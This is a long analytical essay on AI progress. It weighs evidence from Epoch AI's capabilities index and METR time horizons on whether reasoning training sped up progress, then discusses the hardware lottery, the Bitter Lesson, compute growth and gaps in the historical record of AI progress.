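Reasoning training, which OpenAI used for o1, relies on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a maths question with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, but the method is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction.

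A reasoning model also uses more computation on each answer, because every token of its written reasoning takes another pass through the network. Before o1, companies got better answers mainly by training better models, but afterwards they could also get them by having a model write more reasoning.

### Two measures that span the switch

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of the models that have taken it, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates ability to score. The standard curve of this kind is

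p = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the sigmoid, p is the expected score, θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Old and new models don't have to take the same tests, as long as enough models in between have taken both, so the index can continue after single benchmarks saturate.

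Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 150. In theory, a gain of ten points means the same anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumed shape of the curves. Scores also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds results and refits the whole index.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its researchers pay skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They run each AI model six times on each task and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

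p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs to finish a task, p is the model's chance of success, and β is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires also know little about a project before they start, so they take longer than someone who already works on it.

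The ECI and the time horizon aren't independent measures, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested for a change of pace on four metrics.

| Metric | Content | First forecasts use data up to | Evidence of acceleration |
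|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Strong |
| METR time horizon, as a logarithm | Software tasks | January 2024 | Strong |
| Combined maths index | Several maths benchmarks, from competition questions to the much harder FrontierMath | September 2024 | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Writing machine learning code with few attempts | January 2025 | None |

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each metric, where y is the score and t is time:

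| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump and change slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a breakpoint | Can change once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Rises at a speed set by p |
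| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Grows by a constant proportion |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit old data better, even if it predicts badly. The researchers therefore fitted each curve to the early results, measured its error on later ones, then added one more result to the early set and repeated. Their main measure was the typical error over the next six months.

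They also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions each time. One version used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values to check whether more frequent releases were making progress look faster.

On the first three metrics, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on each metric, several gradually accelerating curves did nearly as well. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that it sped up in a single step when reasoning training arrived.

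The winning curve also depends on knowing which models are reasoning models, which no forecaster knew in early 2024. It describes the switch to reasoning training well in hindsight, but it could not have predicted that switch and cannot predict the next one.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily miss a real change of slope.

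### What a forecaster in early 2024 would have predicted

Epoch AI repeated the ECI analysis with data up to 1 September 2026. The record among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among earlier models. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for earlier models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. Since then, the faster growth has added much more to scores than that initial jump.

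The record on 1 September was 162.5, set in June by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon existed in early 2024, but today's scores for older models show what a forecaster could have extrapolated. The best model at the end of February 2024 was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5. Fable 5 came out 2.28 years later, so a trend of 8 points a year predicts

126.5 + 8 × 2.28 = 144.7.

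The actual record was 17.8 points higher, and 17.8/8 is 2.2 years of progress. Other versions of the earlier trend give very different answers:

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Prediction for June 2026 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for late 2021 to April 2024 | 8 | 144.7 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to Claude 3 Opus | 4.1 | 135.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 127.3 | Over 100 |
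| All non-reasoning records, 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 143.7 | 2.9 |

The last line uses models that came out after early 2024, so our forecaster could not have drawn it. The third line shows the trend over the most recent year of data our forecaster had. The record barely moved in that year, so a forecaster who relied on that trend would have expected almost no progress.

The first and last lines are the most reasonable because they use more models, and the trend held on both. But the first line depends on models from 2021 and 2022, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The second line starts only a few months after the first, and the record falls outside the margin on that line.

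The answer may also change with time. If the record was on Epoch AI's reasoning line at the end of November 2026, it stood at 168.6, which was 2.5 years ahead of the first trend and 3.4 years ahead of the last. If the slopes stay the same, the record will be five years ahead of the last trend in early 2028 and five years ahead of the first in about 2030.

The time horizon gives a similar result. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 allow five doublings, which gives

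4 minutes × 2⁵ = 128 minutes.

The measured time horizon for Opus 4.6 was 5.6 times as long as projected from the old trend. That is a lead of 2.5 doublings, or about a year and a half at the old rate. METR's interval for the model runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the lead could be anything from nine months to nearly three years.

The old trend is uncertain here too. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds, so GPT-4 was an eightfold improvement in a year. A forecaster who extended that rate would have predicted a horizon of about 28 hours for February 2026, more than twice what METR measured. This series has too few early points to establish on its own how much progress sped up.

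### Did the speed-up begin before o1?

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that growth on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1. Growth on the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The early date could be a statistical accident, but the non-reasoning models show the same pattern. Their record rose about 11 points, from 126.5 to 137.6, in the year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last large non-reasoning model. That is much closer to the reasoning models' 14 points a year than to the 0.3 points of the year before. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year of fast progress.

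If 11 points a year is the right baseline, Fable 5 was only about one year ahead of it, and reasoning training mainly added a jump. But the apparent stagnation depends on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. If GPT-4's true score was near the bottom of that range, progress was steadier than it looks. The companies may also have used more reinforcement learning in their ordinary models during 2024. If so, the older group's scores would include some of the new method's benefit.

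### Longer answers and larger budgets

Neither measure adjusts for the cost of an answer, so some of the gain comes from spending more each time someone uses a model. Epoch AI could not separate this part of the gain from the part due to training, because longer answers and more reinforcement learning arrived in the same few months.

Pairs of closely related models show how much the two changes achieved together. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1 on the ECI. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it and released 25 days later, scores 139.7. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3 model on the same day, and the reasoning version scores 5.7 points higher. Each gain equals about a year of progress at the old rate, similar to the jump between Epoch AI's two lines.

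Longer answers could explain a jump of that size more easily than a steeper slope. Longer answers alone could have raised the slope for two years only if companies had kept lengthening them and the models had kept benefiting from the extra length.

Larger training budgets could have raised the slope. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. While that share is small, a company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times over without spending much more in total. The ECI showed no slowdown by June 2026, when Fable 5 was half a point above the fitted line.

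A further speed-up may have begun in late 2025 for a different reason. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that share very uncertain.

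Outsiders can't check this conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Epoch AI's public scores may show the same change. The record rose by 13 points a year from o1-mini to October 2025 and by 18 a year from then until June 2026, but each score is uncertain by about three points, which is too much to confirm the change. If the change is real, some of the recent progress attributed to reasoning models in Epoch AI's line came from AI assistance in research.

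### The limits of the time horizon

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it said that it regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it was using. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and longer ones that it can't. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). Once a model can do nearly all of them, a few successes or failures on the longest tasks can move the estimate by many hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement for Opus 4.6 was "extremely noisy."

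Even people close to the measurements have underestimated the pace of progress. On 14 January 2026, the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence, who now works at METR, made forecasts for software engineering and a month later found them much too conservative. Opus 4.6 came out in between, so part of the surprise may have been noise.

The scale has another problem at its lower end. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than those that take two minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

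Most of the gap between GPT-4 (4 minutes) and o1 (40 minutes) lies within this easy stretch, so the first reasoning models looked further ahead of GPT-4 than they were. But that stretch can't explain the later growth from 40 minutes to 12 hours, because over that range difficulty rises almost steadily with the logarithm of human time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, published in November. The update includes much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

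### Progress on work that is hard to check

The remaining explanation is that companies trained their models on the kinds of tasks the metrics contain. Epoch AI acknowledges that its three accelerating metrics consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a weakness in current models, but METR has no comparable results from before 2024 to show whether progress on such tasks changed pace.

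Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

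If success falls with the logarithm of task length, as METR's curve assumes, these rates imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February, but the horizon doubled about every five months, faster than the seven months METR originally estimated. The 80% horizon, calculated the same way, rose only from 13 minutes to 16, which supports Naam's observation that the horizon for reliable work has grown much more slowly. These estimates are rough because most of them fall outside the two-to-eight-hour range that OpenAI reported. The data also cover only seven months of 2026, so they can't show whether the horizon on real research tasks grew more slowly before reasoning training.

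## Why did these methods win, and how much was it the hardware?

Nearly every method that took the lead after 2010 did so on graphics processors or similar chips, which carry out many simple calculations at once. These chips explain much about when the switches happened but less about which methods won, because researchers could run some of the losing methods on the same chips.

### The hardware lottery

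In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea needs several things to go right at once, and it can fail if any one of them goes wrong.

Her earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable computer he designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he struggled to make parts precise enough. About a century later, others rediscovered his main ideas and could use electronic components to show that they worked.

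Hardware also held back neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary techniques by 1989, when they first combined convolutional networks with backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust each weight. But the ordinary processors of the time moved data to and from memory through a single channel, which made training large networks impractically slow. Several groups built specialised chips for neural networks, but the chips had no consumer market to fund further development.

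Software was also a problem for neural networks. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited the logical rules of expert systems. Researchers who wanted to use neural networks mostly had to write their own code in lower-level languages.

These cases are good evidence that hardware can delay an idea, but weaker evidence that it determines which ideas succeed, because Hooker's main examples all succeeded eventually. She accepts that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

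### What graphics processors changed

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. To pass 192 examples through a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 units, a computer has to calculate about 2.1 million outputs (192 × 11,008). Each output is a sum of 4,096 products, and none of the sums depends on another, so a chip with hundreds of small cores can work on many of them at the same time.

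*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) measured the benefit on networks of up to this size by comparing a 240-core gaming card with a two-core processor. It tested two methods that learn from unlabelled data. One was the restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network that researchers stacked to make deep belief networks. The other was sparse coding, which describes each picture as a combination of a few basic patterns.

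| Method | Two-core processor | Graphics processor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machine, 0.6 million weights | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
| Boltzmann machine, 4.2 million weights | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| Boltzmann machine, 37 million weights | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| Boltzmann machine, 45 million weights | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |
| Sparse coding, 3% of patterns active | 191 s | 37.0 s | 5.2 |
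| Sparse coding, 10% of patterns active | 854 s | 55.8 s | 15.3 |

The times are for a million examples with the Boltzmann machines and 5,000 with sparse coding. The largest network took 29 minutes instead of 35 hours. Larger networks gained more because large matrices keep more of the chip busy.

Sparse coding gained much less from the graphics processor. When the share of active patterns fell from 10% to 3%, the ordinary processor took 78% less time, presumably because it could skip more of the work, but the graphics processor took only 34% less. A method that saves time by skipping calculations loses some of that advantage on a chip designed to do them all at once. The comparison is rough, though, because Raina and colleagues used a different algorithm on each chip.

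AlexNet trained for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. If the cards sped up its training by roughly 10 to 70 times, as they did for some other networks, the same training on ordinary processors would have taken between two months and just over a year. Researchers who need to try many designs can't wait that long for each result.

A rich company could train large networks without graphics processors. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. Hooker contrasts this with *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, which did the same task a year later with a small number of graphics processors. Graphics processors made large networks affordable for small groups, such as the three people who built AlexNet.

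But graphics processors had been available for years by then. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) notes that by 2006 researchers were using them to train convolutional networks, and by 2008 support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier that was popular before deep learning. Deep belief networks, which gained so much in Raina and colleagues' tests, did not become the main method in image recognition. AlexNet used ordinary supervised training, and it needed the million labelled photographs that ImageNet supplied.

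### Why transformers train faster

A recurrent network makes poor use of parallel chips because each memory depends on the one before. A text of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 steps in sequence, however many cores the chip has, even during training, when the computer already has the whole text.

A transformer calculates the query, key and value of every token directly from the layer below, so it can process all 1,024 tokens at once. A mask sets the attention weights for later tokens to zero, which prevents the network from using the tokens it is supposed to predict. It can also process a user's question all at once, but it has to generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

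*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, compares how the two kinds of layer scale with n, the number of tokens, and d, the length of the list of numbers for each token.

| | Attention | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of arithmetic | n² · d | n · d² |
| Steps in sequence | Constant | n |
| Longest path between two tokens | Constant | n |

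An attention layer needs n/d times as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer, where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of the vector representing each token. The smaller of the original transformers had a d of 512, so for a 50-token sentence, attention needed about a tenth as much arithmetic. At 512 tokens the amounts are equal, and at 100,000 tokens attention needs about 200 times as much. The transformer was therefore well suited to translating single sentences, the task its inventors tested first.

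Researchers could keep a chip busier with a recurrent network by training on many texts at once, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many long texts can be processed together.

The smaller transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for 12 hours on eight graphics processors and scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison was 26.4, from a group of convolutional networks that used an estimated 23 times as much training compute.

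That estimate probably reflects how well each network used its hardware, as well as how much arithmetic it did. For both sizes of transformer, the stated compute equals the training time multiplied by the number of processors and by about 9.5 trillion operations per second. This suggests that Vaswani and colleagues calculated it from processor time. If they did the same for the rival systems, a network that left half the chip idle would appear to have used twice as much compute as it did.

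The transformer's advantage goes beyond parallel training. When Gundlach and colleagues compared small networks by number of operations instead of time, LSTMs needed about 8 to 29 times as much compute as transformers.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gives a broader explanation, arguing that general methods that use computation have won throughout 70 years of AI research because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers first build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, but then progress levels off and a method based on search or learning overtakes it. He singles out search and learning because both seem able to use almost any amount of extra computation.

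He gives four main examples. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and about 20 years later search combined with learning did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later replaced much of what remained. In vision, learned features replaced designed ones such as SIFT.

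Hooker and Sutton agree that computation mattered, but Sutton emphasizes its falling cost, while Hooker thinks it also matters which kind of computation gets cheaper. Sutton's argument implies that deep learning would eventually have won even if nobody had invented graphics processors. On Hooker's view, a different method might have won in that case.

The transformer's win over the LSTM supports Hooker. The LSTM is a general learning method that improves with more computation, so Sutton's principle doesn't explain why it lost. Its sequential steps are at least part of the reason.

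Statistical translation is another difficult case for Sutton. In the 2000s, Google greatly improved its translation system by training on more text, and Saphra and colleagues report that each doubling of the data added about the same number of BLEU points. The system used a general method and a great deal of computation, but neural networks still replaced it. Sutton's principle helps a forecaster choose between a general method and one built on human knowledge, but it is less useful for choosing between two general methods. To compare those, a forecaster needs to know how quickly each improves with scale and how well it runs on the available chips.

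Sutton also chose examples that fit his argument. He acknowledges that modern vision systems still have some human knowledge built in, because convolution assumes that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. His essay doesn't count the general methods that used large amounts of computation and failed, so we can't tell from it how often such methods succeed.

### Training compute before and after 2010

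Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 important machine learning systems and excluded a few with unusually low values. They found three trends:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| 2010–2022, most systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| 2015–2022, largest systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |

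Growth became much faster around 2010, though there was no visible jump. The first row uses only 19 systems over nearly six decades, but the 95% intervals for the first two doubling times are 17 to 29 months and 4 to 9 months, so the change is much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

Sevilla and colleagues are less sure about the third trend, and Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* calls the division into three eras one of the paper's more speculative contributions. The third trend begins with AlphaGo in late 2015, when large companies started training models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others. At the usual growth rate, that is a lead of roughly one and a half to three years.

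These figures weaken a common explanation for why trends continue after a switch in methods, which is that results depend on compute and compute grows steadily whatever method people use. This explanation could hold for the switches to transformers and pretraining, because the compute used by most systems grew at about the same rate before and after 2016. But the growth rate of compute, measured on a log scale, rose almost fourfold at about the time of the switch to deep learning. If speech recognition followed this general pattern, steady growth in compute can't explain why its error rate in 2015 was back on the 2000–2004 trend.

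ImageNet fits a simple link between compute and results better. After AlexNet, its error rate fell about 4.5 times as fast as before on a log scale, while the growth rate of compute rose by a factor of 3.7. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the earlier ImageNet trend has only two points and Sevilla and colleagues' compute data cover many fields.

The faster growth in compute was probably a result of deep learning as well as a cause of its success. Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, implies growth of only about 1.4-fold a year. After 2010, a further threefold growth a year had to come from other sources, such as the move to graphics processors, larger budgets and longer training. Deep learning gave people a reason to make these changes, because networks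 kept improving as they got larger. A forecaster who treats compute growth as a fixed trend will miss the effect that deep learning's success had on it.

### Rivals to the transformer

If hardware decides which methods win, a rival to the transformer should struggle unless it suits chips designed for matrix multiplication. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an alternative to convolutional networks designed to represent how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors and TPUs. This shows that the chips make capsule networks slow to test, but it doesn't show that they would have won on more suitable hardware.

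Specialised chips may make this problem worse. Hooker writes that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so companies design chips for methods they expect to last. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) argues that the hardware lottery speeds up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already run well, but may exclude promising alternatives too early. He adds that AI models now change every few months, much faster than chips do.

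The demand for alternatives to the transformer comes from its difficulty with long texts. Attention over a long text takes a lot of computation, and, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains, the transformer's store of keys and values grows with every token.

State-space models try to combine the recurrent network's fixed memory with fast training. The simplest version is

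hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

where A and B are learned matrices. Starting from an empty memory, the third step is

h₃ = A²Bx₁ + ABx₂ + Bx₃.

The memory is now a sum of separate terms, so a chip can calculate the terms in parallel and add them in pairs. For 1,024 tokens, this takes about ten rounds of addition instead of 1,024 sequential steps. This method doesn't work for an LSTM because its memory passes through a nonlinear function at every step.

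Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, lets the update to its state depend on the current token and can still be trained in parallel. Its designers wrote the training code to suit how graphics processors use memory. In 2025, IBM and Alibaba released language models that use attention in a minority of their layers and newer recurrent designs in the rest.

The return of recurrence in a form that suits parallel chips supports Hooker's argument. But these models still include some attention, which suggests that it does something a fixed-size memory can't easily do. If so, hardware is only part of the reason for the transformer's success. The comparison is also uneven because engineers have spent years making transformers run faster. One of Yazdanbakhsh's examples is FlashAttention, which calculates attention with fewer slow memory transfers.

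### Counting switches with a common cause

The growth of parallel computing is common to most of the switches. Saphra and colleagues trace this growth to the chip industry. Transistors had used proportionally less power as they shrank, and when that stopped, manufacturers turned to parallel designs to keep improving performance. Researchers then began to use graphics processors for neural networks.

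| Switch | Role of parallel chips |
|---|---|
| Deep learning in images, speech and translation | Made large networks affordable |
| Search joined with learning in Go | Trained and ran AlphaGo's networks |
| Search joined with learning in chess | Trained and ran AlphaZero, but Stockfish's network runs on ordinary processors |
| Transformer | Let researchers train on all tokens at once |
| Self-supervised pretraining in language | Made it affordable to train on huge amounts of text |
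| Reasoning training | Generate many attempts at once, but each attempt is still written one token at a time |

The link between hardware and a method's success is weakest for Stockfish, whose developers designed a network for the processors its users already had. It is also weaker for reasoning training, because writing out a long solution takes many steps that must run one after another.

If one hardware trend helped to select most of the winners, the eight switches aren't eight independent cases. Statisticians can express the loss of information as an effective number of cases:

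effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of cases and ρ is the average correlation between their outcomes. The eight switches count as about 3.3 independent cases if ρ is 0.2, and 1.8 if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured ρ for these switches, and eight cases are too few to estimate it well.

The correlation is probably not close to 1, because ImageNet and Go broke from their earlier trends while speech recognition and chess stayed within the five-year margin. Researchers can adopt new methods for the same reason in different fields without getting the same effect on every benchmark.

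However, all eight switches happened while parallel computation was getting cheaper and training budgets were growing, so a base rate taken from them applies most directly to a future in which both continue. None of the eight shows what happens to a trend when researchers need a new method but can't get more computation.

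## Does the record look smoother than it was?

The record probably leaves out some stalls, but it may also exaggerate some jumps. A switch by definition has a successor, so the list of eight switches since 2010 leaves out any driver that stopped producing gains and was not replaced. Stalled methods, abandoned tests and gains that weren't real are also easy to miss. But people remember dramatic jumps better than small ones.

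### Drivers without a successor

Expert systems are the clearest case missing from the record. XCON, one of the best known, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) minicomputers into manufacturing plans, and its first version used 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). But by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that.

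Governments invested heavily too. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and tried to build parallel computers for logical inference. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), it cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", though he thought it unfair to judge basic research that way so soon. He praised its technical results, including large gains from parallel processing. Watkins, drawing on a *New York Times* report, says executives in Japan credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers.

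The American defence research agency DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. At the end of 1987 it dropped the initiative's main project, a self-driving land vehicle, and moved its computing research towards large numerical calculations. This mattered because DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). *Communications of the ACM* describes a two-decade slump. By 2010, English texts mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak in the 1980s.

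Expert systems may have failed for reasons other than poor performance. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, telephoned companies about commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most of the systems had fallen out of use, while about a third were thriving. The main causes of abandonment seemed to be managerial, such as users not accepting the system or developers leaving. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts more weight on technical limits. Expert systems were unreliable outside the narrow area their rules covered, and they couldn't learn. Both accounts may be right, since Gill studied why companies stopped using systems they already had, while the limits Senator describes help explain why the method didn't spread to harder problems.

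It is less clear whether this stall broke any trend in performance. Chess ratings kept rising steadily, and the error rate on Switchboard fell by almost two-thirds between 1995 and 2004, in the middle of the slump. Neither chess programs nor speech recognition depended on expert systems. A benchmark record can therefore miss the collapse of a field's most prominent method, either because other methods were doing well or because the failing method had no benchmark.

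Missing stalls could change a base rate a lot. If trends survived six of eight recorded switches, adding two drivers that stalled without a successor would lower the survival rate from 75% to 60%. But nobody knows how many such cases to add. Senator counts an earlier AI winter, a period of low funding and pessimism, from the mid-1970s to 1980. According to Communications of the ACM, that winter never happened, and AI research grew steadily in the 1970s.

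The record also depends on who wrote it. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, notes that AI researchers and developers wrote most histories of the field, usually from an American perspective. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, during an AI winter in the United States.

A method that looks like a failure can also come back into use. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple neural networks, and funding for them soon fell to almost nothing. A list made in 1980 of methods that had failed to drive progress would have included neural networks.

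### Forecasts that people kept

People often cite past hype as a reason to discount current AI forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) examined that argument for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, by reading histories of AI and finding the original predictions.

He found that a widely used collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI was far from representative. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Together, these groups supplied 71% of the forecasts. The people who assembled the collection had links to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews, so these forecasts were easy for them to find.

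Famous predictions make early researchers look more uniformly optimistic than they were. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Some researchers were too optimistic, though. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years.

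The collection contains only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from growth in computing power. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful programs for narrow jobs, not human-level AI. The collapse of expert systems is therefore good evidence that a driver of progress can stall, but weak evidence about how well people forecast human-level AI. He didn't compile funding figures, so his study can't show how far support fell after each wave of hype.

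### Stalled methods, dropped tests and false gains

A chart of the best result to date can't go down, and a method disappears from it as soon as another method does better. The English–German translation record kept rising until 2015 because syntax-based systems overtook phrase-based ones, which were still the standard method but had almost stopped improving. A forecaster who wants to know whether the current driver is running out of gains needs a separate line for each method.

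Benchmarks also drop out of the record. The ImageNet classification series, for example, stops in 2017, before it could flatten completely. Benchmarks with few reported improvements are even less visible. Ott and colleagues could study the shape of progress on only 29% of the benchmarks they collected, because the rest had too few records. Their finding that steady growth was the most common pattern therefore applies only to benchmarks on which researchers kept reporting better results. The others may have been too hard, too easy or unpopular.

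Some reported gains disappear when researchers repeat the comparison fairly. SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, published a news account of several cases:

| Method | Result of the fairer comparison |
|---|---|
| Pruning, which removes unneeded connections from a network | Blalock and colleagues examined 81 algorithms and found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years |
| Search ranking | A 2019 analysis put the best performance in 2009 |
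| Neural recommendation systems | Six of seven failed to beat simpler, older methods that researchers had tuned carefully |
| Loss functions for image retrieval, which define what a network is trained to minimise | Musgrave compared a dozen and found no gain in accuracy since 2006 |

In each of these areas, a chart of the published claims would show progress that may not have happened. In recommendation systems, readers could even have mistaken the claims for evidence of a change in what drove progress, because a neural method appeared to replace an older one.

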